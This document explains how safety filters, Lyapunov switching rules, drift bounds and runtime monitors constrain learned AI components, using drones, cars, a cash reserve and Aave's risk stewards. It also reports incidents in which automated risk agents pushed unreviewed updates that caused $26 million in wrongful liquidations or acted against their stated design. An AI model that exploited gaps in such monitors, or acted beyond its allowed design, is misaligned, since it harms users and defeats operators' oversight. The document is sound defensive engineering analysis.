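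Under all these rules, an AI component must wait before it can correct a poor choice or respond to changed conditions. A rule based on the state can be much less restrictive. Branicky proved that a system is stable if, whenever a controller returns, its own Lyapunov function is lower than when that controller last handed over. In the example, the first controller hands over with V₁ at 9.05. A filter applying this rule would refuse to switch back to it a quarter turn later, when V₁ is 820, but could accept after half a turn, when V₁ is 7.4. The wait is about one second instead of 11.5. Unlike a dwell-time rule, which needs only a clock, the filter has to measure the state accurately.

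### The quadcopter with 81 certified gain sets

Tsai and colleagues (September 2026) certify their quadcopter's stability with a common Lyapunov function of the form xᵀPx. Their library contains 3⁴ = 81 controllers, which combine a response speed of 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times nominal for each of the three axes with one of three heading settings. The learned component's reward contains no safety penalty.

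The theorem guarantees that the drone's tracking errors stay inside an ellipsoid that fits within a set limit on each error. The only disturbance it includes is the fourth derivative of the planned path, a measure of how abruptly the path changes, so it does not account for wind. It also assumes an exact model, motors that never reach their limits, and feedback that acts continuously, whereas the simulated controller updated every 20 milliseconds. The theorem does not cover obstacles or any other limit that is not expressed in terms of the tracking errors.

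For comparison, the researchers trained a second component in the same way on a library with a wider range of speeds, 0.6, 1 and 1.6. Each of the library's 81 controllers is stable on its own, but the program that had found P for the first library, with a margin of 0.006, returned a slightly negative margin for this one. As with the damping of 4, this rules out a proof based on a common P, but other proofs may still be possible.

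In the ordinary tests, the drone had to fly to a new position by a deadline and hover there. The researchers counted a flight as safe if the drone kept within limits on altitude, tilt and sideways distance. Fixed gains flew 40 times in each condition, and each learned component flew 200 times. The table gives the percentage of flights that were safe, followed by the percentage that met the deadline:

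| Condition | Fixed gains from the certified library | Learned switching, certified library | Learned switching, uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
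| Joint test | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The joint test combined the model errors, noise and delay with wind of 1.5 m/s. In the separate 100-millisecond test, every policy failed and the motors reached their limits.

The nominal flights did not reveal a difference between the certified library and the uncertified one. They also gave little evidence about the edge of the ellipsoid, because they all began near its centre, where V was at most 0.11% of its boundary value. V grows with the square of the distance, so these flights began no more than about 3% of the way out. The 700 flights from across the certified region provide the missing evidence. They combined 100 starting states, with V between 5% and 90% of its boundary value, with seven policies: the fixed gains, five trained versions of the learned component and random switching. The drone never left the ellipsoid, and its motors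 stayed within their limits, as the theorem assumes. This is good evidence that the theorem holds in the simulator when the model is right.

The delay tests are harder to interpret. The theorem does not cover delay, so the common P may not be what protected the drone. The uncertified library also contains faster controllers, and fast feedback generally tolerates delay badly. Flying that library's fastest controller under the same delay, without switching, would help show whether speed or switching caused the failures.

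Learned switching performed modestly better than fixed gains, reducing the average hover error from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres (18%) and bringing the drone to its target less than a hundredth of a second sooner. In a further 40 scenarios, the improvement was 18.7%. Doubling the minimum time between choices to 0.2 seconds cut switching by 46% and still left a 16.6% improvement. A short dwell time would therefore have reduced this drone's performance only slightly, although the stability proof does not require one.

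### Accepting only actions that lower V

In another approach, the AI component can propose any action, but the system accepts the action only if it lowers V. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) traces this idea to Perkins and Barto, who in 2002 restricted a learning agent to actions that lower a given Lyapunov function. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a related design in which an agent learns when to switch among controllers built from Lyapunov functions, and any switching policy it learns is safe.

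The rule restricts the AI component more than a safety limit does. Suppose V is the cash reserve's distance from 72 and revenue is exactly 4. At a balance of 100, every payout from 0 to 10 is safe, but only payouts above 4 lower V, so the AI component cannot save up for a large bill. At 60, only payouts below 4 lower V. If revenue can vary between 2 and 6, no payout is certain to lower V when the balance is within 2 of its target. The designer has to relax the rule there and accept that the balance will settle near 72 rather than exactly at 72.

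The required decrease must also be achievable. A rule that V must fall by 10 a day is impossible to meet from a balance of 100, because even the largest payout reduces the balance by only 6. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty* sets its threshold from the best decrease that any admissible action can achieve, which matters when limits on the actions change. But it uses the threshold as a penalty in training, which discourages bad actions without blocking them.

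When V is a trained network, someone must also prove that every state in the region has an action that lowers V. One way is to prove that the action chosen by a fixed policy always lowers V. Richards and colleagues describe a check that uses a finite set of points. If the one-step change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within τ of a checked point, then a decrease of more than Lτ at each checked point proves a decrease everywhere. With L = 2 and τ = 0.05, each point must show a decrease of more than 0.1. Close to the operating point the decrease approaches zero, so the check needs ever more closely spaced points and can never reach the operating point.

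*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) adjusts a learned function while the system runs, so that the function keeps falling at the required rate. It demonstrates the method on a cart that balances a pole. The method needs the machine's equations to predict the next state, and its stability proof holds only if the adjustment remains feasible.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a method that needs no model. It combines a trained policy with a fallback controller already known to reach the goal. The wrapper uses the policy's *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, as a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed. It stores a reference value, and when the critic's estimate for the current state exceeds that value by a set margin, the trained policy acts and the new estimate becomes the reference. Otherwise, the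 trained policy acts with a probability that decays over time, and the fallback acts in the remaining cases. Inside the goal region, the fallback always acts.

The theorem's main conditions are that the critic has an upper limit, that the fading probabilities add up to a finite number, and that the fallback reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε. The critic can then rise by the margin only finitely many times, and the random turns eventually stop. From then on the fallback acts alone, so the whole system reaches the goal with the same probability. The critic does not have to be accurate, because the guarantee comes entirely from the fallback. However, the requirement that the fallback work from every starting state is hard to meet for a machine that can tip over or run out of room.

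The theorem also gives no useful deadline for reaching the goal. In the pendulum task, the critic's upper limit is 0 and the margin is about 0.0155. Starting from −300, the critic could rise by that margin about 19,000 times before reaching its limit, but each test lasts only 200 steps. The results depended heavily on how fast the random turns faded. With the best-trained policy, the strictest setting reached the goal in all 100 trials and scored −215 on average. The policy alone reached it in 77 trials and scored −341, and the fallback alone reached it every time but scored −373. With a poorly trained policy, the loosest setting reached the goal in only 2 of 100 trials, although both settings satisfy the theorem's conditions.

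Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations. It checks the state the system has already reached, not the state the next action will produce. In one task, an underwater vehicle must reach an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained policy and the strictest setting, the vehicle reached the opening in every trial but scored −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

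## Bounded drift

A Lyapunov function must decrease, but for some quantities an operator only needs to know how fast they can change. One example is a lending market's *supply cap*, the maximum total amount of a given token that users may deposit. The cap has no operating point to return to, but if it rose a hundredfold overnight, the market could fill with collateral that liquidators cannot sell.

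Let V(x) be any number computed from the state, such as that cap or the reserve's balance. The *drift* of V is its change in one step, V(x') − V(x), or the expected value of that change if the disturbance is random. Control engineers also use "drift" for the term f(x) in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, a common way to write a machine's motion, because f(x) gives the motion when the action u is zero. In machine learning, *data drift* means that the inputs a model receives have changed since its training. For example, a drone hovering in place has data drift if it encounters a new kind of weather.

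### Limits per step, per period and on average

| Bound | What must hold for every admissible action |
|---|---|
| Worst case per step | V(x') − V(x) ≤ δ for every disturbance |
| Over a window of N steps | V rises by at most D between any two moments up to N steps apart |
| In expectation | E[V(x')] − V(x) ≤ c, where E averages over the disturbance |

These conditions limit rises. To limit falls, a designer applies them to −V.

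The unrestricted reserve falls by at most 8 in a day, so it can fall by 56 in a week. Suppose the interface also limits payouts to 30 in any seven days. The AI component can still pay 10 on each of the first three days of every week, but the reserve rises by at least 2 on each of the other four, so it loses at most 16 a week. Starting from 100, it first drops below its floor of 20 on day 31 instead of day 11. The seven-day window has to roll forward every day, because if the count restarted each Monday, the component could pay out 30 from Friday to Sunday and another 30 from Monday to Wednesday.

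A bound on the expected change allows much larger single steps. If the fund let its AI component bet 50 on a fair coin toss, the expected change would be zero, but the fund would lose 50 half the time.

### What a bound on expected drift guarantees

For random disturbances, Lyapunov's condition becomes

E[V(x')] − V(x) ≤ −ℓ(x) + c

Schoellig and colleagues state this condition for a system under one fixed policy. V is non-negative and grows with the distance from the operating point. The cost ℓ(x) is zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere, and the constant c is the amount the randomness adds in each step. V falls on average far from the operating point, where ℓ is larger than c, but may rise close to it.

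To cover an AI component that could take any admissible action, the inequality must hold for every such action in every state. It then also holds for a component that picks at random or bases its choice on the past, because an average of numbers that are all within a limit is also within it. But the component must know nothing about the coming disturbance beyond its distribution. An agent that sees a price move before it acts can choose an action that the move makes harmful.

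The condition limits the long-run average of ℓ. Over N steps, the changes in V add up to its final value minus its starting value. Since V cannot go below zero, its total fall is at most its starting value V(x₀). Adding up the inequality and dividing by N gives

average expected ℓ ≤ c + V(x₀)/N

and the last term vanishes as N grows.

Suppose an autopilot halves the gap y between a drone's altitude and its target every second. The AI component can add a correction u of up to 1 metre either way, and wind adds a random w with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so y' = y/2 + u + w. With V = y², the expected next value is

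(y/2 + u)² + 1 ≤ y²/4 + |y| + 2

Since |y| is at most y²/4 + 1, the expected drift is at most −y²/2 + 3. So ℓ is y²/2, c is 3, and the long-run average of y² is at most 6, whatever the AI component does. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.4 metres. A component that always pushes upwards by 1 metre produces an average y² of 5.33, so the bound is close to what a bad component can cause.

A bound on the average of y² does not limit the largest gap. If gusts have no maximum size, the gap will eventually exceed any height. The bound does limit how often large gaps occur. In the long run, y² can be 600 or more at most 1% of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 6. The gap is therefore 24.5 metres or more at most 1% of the time, which is much less reassuring near a power line than over an empty field.

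### The chance of ever reaching a dangerous level

If no action raises V in expectation, the sequence of its values is a *supermartingale*. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, over any length of time. If we stop the process when V first reaches 100, its expected value is still at most 1. That expected value is also at least 100p, where p is the probability of reaching 100, so p is at most 1/100.

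The bound is exact in the worst case, because an AI component that can place any fair bet can stake everything on a 1% chance of turning 1 into 100. An operator with 1,000 independent systems under this guarantee should therefore be prepared for as many as ten to reach the dangerous level.

This kind of bound can loosen the reserve's limits at a known price. Suppose revenue is either 2 or 6 each day, with equal probability and independently of everything else. The worst case allows a flat payout limit of only 2. With a limit of 3, a long enough run of bad days would break the floor. To bound the chance of that, take

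V(x) = 0.5437^(x − 20)

which is 1 at the floor and grows as the balance falls. At a payout of 3, the balance falls by 1 or rises by 3, and the base 0.5437 makes the expected value of V stay exactly the same. Smaller payouts make it fall. Starting from a balance of 30, V is 0.0023, so the reserve ever drops below 20 with probability at most 0.23%. From 40, the bound is about 5 in a million. With a limit of 4, the average revenue, no such function exists, and a component that always pays the maximum is certain to break the floor eventually.

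The gain depends entirely on the assumed distribution. If bad days come in clusters, as they do in a recession, the true probability could be far higher, but the worst-case limit of 2 would still hold.

A small upward drift also weakens the bound over time. If the expected value of V can rise by c per step, the chance that V reaches 100 within n steps is at most (1 + nc)/100. With c = 0.01, the bound is 2% after 100 steps and 100% after 9,900 steps, when it no longer guarantees anything.

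Ansaripour and colleagues combine an expected bound with a worst-case one. Their V falls on average by a fixed amount whenever it is above a level M, and they assume that no policy can move the state further than a fixed distance in one step. A single step from below M can then raise V only to some level a, and V must reach a + δ before the system leaves its target region. The supermartingale bound limits the chance of that to a/(a + δ). If a is 9 and δ is 1, the system leaves with probability at most 90% each time, so the chance that it leaves 50 times is at most about 0.5%. The system always returns because V falls on average, and eventually it stays. The proof covers only one trained policy, because only the step-size assumption applies to every policy.

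### How Aave's limits compound

Aave limits how far a parameter can move in each step. Its *Risk Steward* is a smart contract through which an appointed adviser can change a market's parameters without a full vote. BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* sets two limits on each parameter, a maximum change and a minimum delay before the next change. The maximum can be absolute or relative to the current value. With an absolute limit of 5 percentage points, a ratio of 65% can move to between 60% and 70%. With a relative limit of 50%, a cap of 1,000,000 can move to between 500,000 and 1,500,000.

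Absolute steps add up, while relative steps multiply. In June 2026, LlamaRisk listed the current limits in *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment*, which proposed cutting the delay for some of them from 72 hours to 36. In 30 days that means 20 changes instead of 10:

| Parameter | Largest single change | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply or borrow cap | 100% of current value | 1,024-fold | 1,048,576-fold |
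| Extra interest when a pool is nearly empty | 20 points | 200 points | 400 points |
| Target share of deposits on loan | 3 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Liquidation threshold | 0.5 points | 5 points | Delay stays at 72 hours |
| Liquidation bonus | 0.5 points | 5 points | Delay stays at 72 hours |

Aave counts the delay for each parameter separately, so the threshold and the bonus can move at the same time. In a month, WETH's threshold could rise from 84% to 89% and its bonus from 5% to 10%. The price drop that could cause bad debt would then shrink from 11.8% to 2.1%, according to the solvency condition for sudden price falls.

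The caps can grow much faster. Their 1,024-fold limit is close to no limit at all, since a cap of 1 million tokens could pass a billion in a month. A 100% limit on decreases lets the adviser cut a cap to almost nothing in a single step. Being able to cut caps faster than raise them is useful because in an emergency the operator wants to stop new deposits at once and has no comparable need to admit them at once.

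Advisers do double caps repeatedly. On 30 July 2026, LlamaRisk recommended raising the supply cap for BTC.b, a token that tracks bitcoin, from 20 to 40 (*Risk Stewards*, 2026). By 7 August the cap was 80, and LlamaRisk recommended raising it to 160. These recommendations amount to an eightfold rise in eight days, close to the fastest the delay permits. Demand drove at least some cap increases. On the Monad network, depositors of the dollar token USDe had filled all but 873 units of a 40-million cap before LlamaRisk recommended doubling it.

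Two organisations have to sign these changes. After Chaos Labs left, LlamaRisk took over the recommendations and Aave Labs the technical review, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*. The contract permits the thousandfold change, but both organisations would have to sign ten times to reach it. For the automated updates, which had no such review, Aave's voters had approved a tighter limit of 30% in Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025). The same document left markets below $5 million to manual control, partly because 30% might be too little for a small, fast-growing market.

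Aave's limits have also loosened over time, which shows that a drift bound can itself drift if an operator can relax it. BGD Labs started with limits of 0.25 points on the liquidation threshold and 5 points on the extra interest, to avoid trusting the system too much at first. The current limits are 0.5 and 20 points.

### Venus's reasoning about compounding

*Risk Stewards* proposes a similar system for Venus, another lending protocol. Caps could change by up to 50% a day with immediate effect. Larger changes would wait six hours, during which approved reviewers could reject them. *Risk Stewards* notes that three maximum increases would compound to raise a cap from 1 million to 3.375 million, but argues that people monitoring the market would notice and step in well before this became a problem.

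Venus allows smaller steps than Aave, but its limit is looser because the steps can repeat three times as often. In three days, a cap can grow 3.4-fold on Venus and twofold on Aave. In 30 days, a cap on Venus could grow about 192,000-fold. The argument about monitoring is reasonable for a cap, which only restricts new deposits or loans, but it relies on the expectation that somebody will be watching rather than on a guarantee about every action.

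The limit on *collateral factors*, which determine how much users can borrow against their deposits, is harder to defend. Venus proposes allowing changes of up to 5% of the current value every 48 hours. The proposal warns that a cut of 2 percentage points in a large market can push borrowers into liquidation, but the contract would immediately apply a 4-point cut to a factor of 80%. The limit prevents an immediate 2-point cut only for factors below 40%. Increases also compound, so fifteen maximum increases in 30 days would raise a factor from 40% to 83%.

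Relative limits also block any increase from zero, because any percentage of zero is zero. Venus's steward can therefore never open borrowing in a market whose borrow cap is zero. The proposal describes this as an advantage, since opening such a market is the riskiest step and should require a full vote. Changes to interest-rate rules have no size to limit, because each one replaces the whole program that calculates the rate, so every change would have to wait for review.

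### The proposal for 36 hours

LlamaRisk had tightened Aave's caps to just above current use. This limited Aave's exposure, but healthy markets kept hitting their caps and then had to wait 72 hours. Its proposal would shorten the delay for caps and interest rates but keep it at 72 hours for collateral parameters. LlamaRisk argues that this would not weaken any limit on the size of a change.

That is true of a single change, but over a month, halving the delay allows 20 doublings instead of 10, so a cap can grow 1,048,576-fold rather than 1,024-fold. In March, LlamaRisk had urged Aave to ask, before delegating a parameter, what the most extreme permitted updates would do. The proposal does not apply that test to 20 doublings in a row.

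Aave does not appear to have adopted the change by the end of August 2026. The proposal received one supportive reply, and the discussion closed after 30 days without a recorded vote. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) for June lists the change as proposed, and neither the July nor the August update mentions it.

A second limit could allow the shorter delay without letting increases compound indefinitely. For example, the contract could let a cap double every 36 hours but never exceed four times the value that voters last approved. An adviser could then quadruple the cap within three days to handle a busy week, but a faulty or hostile adviser could not raise it further.

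### A speed limit that caused liquidations

The wrongful liquidations on Aave on 10 March 2026 were a direct result of a per-step limit. The cap on wstETH's exchange rate follows the formula

cap = r · (1 + g · t)

where r is the reference rate, t is the time in years since the reference date, and g is the largest yearly growth allowed. The published figures imply that g was roughly 9%.

Chaos Labs explained, in its reply to questions about the *Post-Mortem*, that nobody had updated r for more than a year. r was well below the live rate of about 1.229, but its date was equally old, so the formula added more than a year of growth and gave a cap of at least 1.26. The outdated values were harmless because this cap was above the live rate.

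At 11:46 UTC, Chaos Labs's software submitted an update, according to Rekt's *Aave*. An automatic system carried it out one block later, and nobody reviewed it. This was the first update that the new agent had ever sent, LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* notes. It was meant to raise r by 6.1%, but the 3% limit stopped r about halfway, while the date moved all the way:

| Reference rate r | Reference date | Resulting cap | Position relative to the live rate |
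|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1572 (old) | Over a year ago (old) | At least 1.26 | Above |
| 1.2282 (intended) | 7 days ago (intended) | 1.230 | Just above |
| 1.1919 (limited) | Over a year ago (old) | At least 1.30 | Above |
| 1.1919 (limited) | 7 days ago (intended) | 1.194 | 2.85% below |

Only the last combination does damage, and Aave received it. The victims were using a mode that lets people borrow more against closely related tokens, so they had little room for error. Any account in that mode with a health factor below 1.0288 could then be liquidated. An account at 1.02, for example, fell to 0.99.

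Liquidators acted immediately. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports liquidations of $21.2 million in Aave's main Ethereum market and $5.7 million in a second market, together slightly more than Chaos Labs's total of $26 million. Third parties gained about 499 ETH. Chaos Labs's *Post-Mortem* attributes 382 ETH of this to buying collateral below its true price and most of the rest to the ordinary liquidation bonus.

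LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes. Chaos Labs cut the borrow cap for wstETH to 1 in both markets to stop new loans, then corrected r by hand. Aave had no bad debt but still had to fund compensation. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports the funding as 141.5 ETH recovered from the liquidations and up to 345 ETH from Aave's treasury.

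### Why separate limits cannot protect linked values

Separate limits on r and its date allowed a combination of extreme changes that put the cap below the live rate. Tightening the limits does not reliably help. With a limit of 1% instead of 3%, r would have reached only 1.1688, and the cap would have ended almost 5% too low.

Part of the trouble was that Aave applied half of a proposal. The old pair of values was safe, and so was the intended pair, but limiting one value and accepting the other created a pair that nobody had chosen. When values depend on each other, a contract should accept or reject them together. If the contract had rejected the whole update because r was out of range, the old cap would have stayed in place and no one would have lost anything.

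Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator of the software but called the failure an "integration gap" that "cannot arise" when updates come regularly. It explained that the 3% limit had to suit every token with such a cap, including ones that grow faster. For wstETH, whose rate rises by less than 0.1% a week, 3% would normally be ample. But this assumes that the operator updates the rate regularly, which the contract did not enforce. The assumption was already false on the first day, because nobody had updated the rate for a year and the new agent had to start from that old value.

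The company planned two changes to its own software. If r cannot reach its target in one step, the software will choose an earlier date to match the limited value. For r = 1.1919, that date would have been about four months before the update. The software will also check that the new cap stays above the live rate plus some expected growth. Both changes would have prevented this incident, but they don't change what the contract accepts. Chaos Labs said it and BGD Labs were still discussing safeguards in the contract itself.

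LlamaRisk also asked for the power to co-sign updates and for private access to the tests behind each agent, because outsiders could see only what reached the blockchain. It cited an earlier case, from February 2026, in which an automated program for WETH's interest rates lowered the extra interest during a shortage, although its published design called for raising it. The program kept the extra interest below the stated minimum for over 125 hours. A limit on the size of each change cannot enforce a minimum, since a series of small permitted steps can cross it.

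*[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* proposes a one-day delay before each update takes effect, which would give LlamaRisk or a separate emergency group time to review and cancel it. The existing limits would remain. The proposal starts with manual updates and leaves automated ones, the kind that failed in March, for later. It exempts emergency cuts to the caps because they would be of little use after a day's delay.

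One forum member suggested a circuit breaker that pauses liquidations when the price falls abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must sometimes be below the live rate in order to reject a manipulated rate. This is a sound objection to a rule that the cap must always exceed the live rate, because under that rule an attacker who doubled the live rate could force the cap up with it.

A drift bound avoids this problem if it applies to the value Aave uses for wstETH, which is the lower of the live rate and the cap. The contract could compute that value before and after each update, and reject any update that lowers it by more than, say, 0.1%. The 10 March update would have lowered it by 2.85%, so the contract would have rejected it. If an attacker inflated the live rate, the cap would stay in place and continue to limit the price. However, the rule would also block an operator from lowering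 the cap from 1.26 to 1.23 during such an attack, so that change would need a person's approval.

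## Safety filters that correct the AI's proposals

A supervisor that rejects a car's proposed acceleration has to supply another one, whereas a smart contract that rejects an update can keep the old value.

A safety filter is therefore a function φ that takes the current state x and the proposal u and returns the action to execute. In every state x of the invariant set S, it should meet two conditions:

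1. φ(x, u) is a safe action, whatever admissible u the AI component proposes.
2. φ(x, u) = u if u is already safe.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) calls a filter *perfect* if it meets both conditions and S is the largest control invariant set. For the cash reserve, the perfect filter pays out the smaller of u and x − 18. A filter that always paid nothing would meet only the first condition.

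Many real filters meet the second condition only approximately. In the blend that Singletary and colleagues used on the X-62, the backup command's share is e^(−βh), where h is the safety margin and β is a constant. The share is 100% at the boundary, where h is zero, and falls to about 5% when βh reaches 3. The blend therefore changes safe commands near a limit a little, but the pilot feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden takeover.

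### Barrier functions and their quadratic program

A barrier function b is non-negative exactly on S, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

db/dt ≥ −αb

Here α is a positive constant. The value of b may fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but must not fall at the boundary, where it is zero. The requirement at the boundary is Nagumo's condition.

Suppose a robot is at position 8 and must not pass 10. Its action u is its speed, and the AI component proposes 5. Let b = 10 − x, which is now 2 and falls at the rate u. With α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ 2, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

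minimise (u − 5)² subject to u ≤ 2

The filter reduces the proposed speed from 5 to 2. It would leave a proposal of 1.5 unchanged, as well as any speed away from the limit. If the AI component keeps proposing 5, the gap to the limit shrinks from 2 to 0.74 after one second and 0.27 after two, but never reaches zero.

With more than one action variable, the filter changes the proposal only as much as it must. If the robot moves in a plane and the proposed velocity is 5 towards the wall and 3 along it, the nearest permitted velocity is 2 towards the wall and 3 along it. Minimising a squared distance under linear limits is a *quadratic program*, and computers solve small ones very quickly. Schoellig and colleagues note that the barrier condition is linear in u for any machine of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. For systems that move in steps, the condition may not be linear, which can make the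 optimisation harder.

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. For the braking car, b = d − v²/10, and the condition limits the acceleration to 5(αb/v − 1). At 20 m/s, that gives:

| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration with α = 1 (m/s²) | Highest acceleration with α = 10 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 3 (no restriction) | 3 (no restriction) |
| 60 m | 0 | 3 (no restriction) |
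| 45 m | −3.75 | 3 (no restriction) |
| 42 m | −4.5 | 0 |
| 41 m | −4.75 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 |

With α = 10, the limits match the car's safe accelerations for a supervisor that checks every 0.1 seconds. With α = 1, the filter starts braking the car at 60 m, although it could safely hold its speed until 42 m. This makes the ride smoother but leaves the AI component much less freedom.

A large α is dangerous if the filter checks too rarely. Suppose α is 3 for the robot at position 8, and the filter checks every half second. The limit is 6, so the filter allows the proposed speed of 5, and by the next check the robot is at 10.5. For this robot, α times the interval between checks must not exceed 1. The version for systems that move in steps ensures this by requiring b(x') ≥ (1 − s)b(x), with s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the filter acts only when the next state would lie outside S, and smaller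 values make it act sooner.

The hard part is finding b, whose formula has to describe a control invariant set. The formula d − v²/10 does this, but the car's distance d alone does not, because d falls at the rate v and no acceleration changes v instantly. Wabersich and colleagues avoid a separate search by building b from a convex control invariant set that the designer has already computed. They find the factor by which the set must shrink or grow around the operating point for its edge to touch the state, and subtract that factor from 1. For a set from −10 to 10 and a state of 8, the factor is 0.8 and b is 0.2. If the designer also has a larger, robust invariant set around the first, the filter brings a state that has moved between the two sets back into the first. They ran the filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest computation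 took 28 microseconds.

### Predictive filters and why they never run out of plans

A *predictive safety filter* needs a model of the system and a small *terminal set* in which staying safe is easy, such as the states where a car is stopped in front of the wall, but it doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. The filter accepts a proposal only if it can find a backup plan that starts from the resulting state, breaks no rule and ends in the terminal set. It then stores that plan. If it finds no plan, it rejects the proposal and executes the first action of the plan it stored earlier.

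The example car moves in one-second steps and changes its speed by at most 5 m/s in each. It starts 60 m from the wall at 15 m/s. The filter looks for four-step plans, and the AI component always proposes to speed up.

| Second | Distance and speed | Where speeding up would lead | Action executed | Plan now stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 m, 15 m/s | 42.5 m, 20 m/s: can still stop | Speed up | Brake four times |
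| 2 | 42.5 m, 20 m/s | 20 m, 25 m/s: no plan | Brake | Brake three times, then stand still |
| 3 | 25 m, 15 m/s | 7.5 m, 20 m/s: no plan | Brake | Brake twice, then stand still |
| 4 | 12.5 m, 10 m/s | 0 m, 15 m/s: no plan | Brake | Brake once, then stand still |
| 5 | 5 m, 5 m/s | Into the wall | Brake | Stand still |
| 6 | 2.5 m, at rest | 0 m, 5 m/s: no plan | Stand still | Stand still |

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) proves by induction that if such a filter has a plan at the start, it has one at every later step. The filter accepts a proposal only when it has found a new plan, which it stores. If it rejects the proposal, it carries out the first action of the plan it already has. The remaining actions still lead to the terminal set, and the filter adds one more action that keeps the system there, giving it a complete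 plan for the next step.

The argument requires a terminal set that the system can stay in and a model that predicts the next state correctly. If there are disturbances, the plan must leave enough room for them. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) tested a predictive filter with no terminal set on simulated parking. The filter caused no collisions in their tests, but they state that their formulation does not guarantee that a plan will always exist.

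The number of steps in a plan also limits what the AI component can do. With three-step plans, the filter would never let the car reach 20 m/s, even on an empty road, because a car at that speed needs four steps to stop.

Filters search for plans in different ways. Schoellig and colleagues describe an optimisation over the whole sequence of actions that keeps the first action as close as possible to the proposal. Another method, which needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre and checks whether it would break a rule. Singletary and colleagues' aircraft filter uses a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre, so they did not have to compute a safe set for a model with eight variables.

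Park and colleagues draw plans at random, favoring ones that look safe. If none is safe, the filter falls back on its stored plan, so an unlucky draw limits the AI component's freedom but doesn't endanger anyone. They can also bound this loss of freedom. With 757 samples, if the filter overrides a proposal, then at most 10% of the plans it could have drawn were safe, except with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The bound depends on how the filter draws its samples, so a filter that rarely samples the safe plans can satisfy it and still miss an obvious one.

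### Shields for discrete systems

If a system has a finite number of states, a designer can treat control as a two-player game. The AI component makes a move, the disturbance produces the worst outcome it can, and the AI component loses if the system ever breaks the safety rule. A *shield* computes every losing move in advance and removes it from the AI component's options.

Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with a charger at one end and three places beyond it. In each turn it must move one place in or out, which uses 1 or 2 units of charge depending on the floor. It loses if its charge reaches zero away from the charger. The designer first marks those states as losing, then repeatedly marks every state in which each available move could lead to a marked one. The table shows the lowest charge that is still unmarked:

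| Places from the charger | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round changes nothing. This procedure is the backward computation for invariant sets, applied to a finite system. At run time, the shield only looks up the answer. A robot one place out may go further only with a charge of at least 6, because the move could use 2 units and the robot then needs 4 to get home. To go further from the second place, it needs at least 8. If it left the charger with 10 units, it can reach the end of the corridor only if its first two moves use 1 unit each. A fixed rule would either ban the last place or sometimes strand the robot.

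The shield removes no move that is safe in the model, so it is a perfect filter for that model. The difficulty is the number of states. Oh and colleagues note that designers usually build shields on a finite abstraction of the real system, whereas other filters work directly on the continuous state. For a car, the designer would have to divide distance and speed into cells and treat every state in a cell as the worst one, which makes the shield more cautious.

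### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers often have a simple controller that they trust and a learned one that performs better, and a *Simplex architecture* uses both. The learned controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether the state is still well inside the region from which the trusted controller can recover. If the state gets too close to the edge of that region, the monitor switches control to the trusted controller. It switches back only when the state is well inside the region again, so that control doesn't flip back and forth. The broader term for this kind of supervision is *runtime assurance*, which also covers filters that adjust the learned controller's proposal instead of replacing it.

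The region can be the ellipsoid from a Lyapunov function, so the proof has to cover only the simple controller, not the learned one. But a monitor that checks only the state must assume the worst proposal. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it must take over a car travelling at 20 m/s when the wall is 43.2 m away. A filter that also checks the proposal would let the car hold its speed until the wall is 42 m away.

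Switching is also difficult when there are many rules, because it is hard to design a single backup manoeuvre that respects them all. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) simulated a spacecraft with limits on both its movement and its orientation. A barrier-function filter kept the craft within every limit for 2,000 simulated seconds while a controller deliberately pushed against them.

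### What each filter computes and how much it restricts

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Computed at each step | What the AI component loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid b | A small optimisation | States outside the set that b describes, and speed near its edge |
| Predictive | A model and a small terminal set | A search for a plan, or a simulation of one | Proposals for which the search finds no plan |
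| Shield | Every losing move | A table lookup | Only losing moves, plus some safe ones if the cells are coarse |
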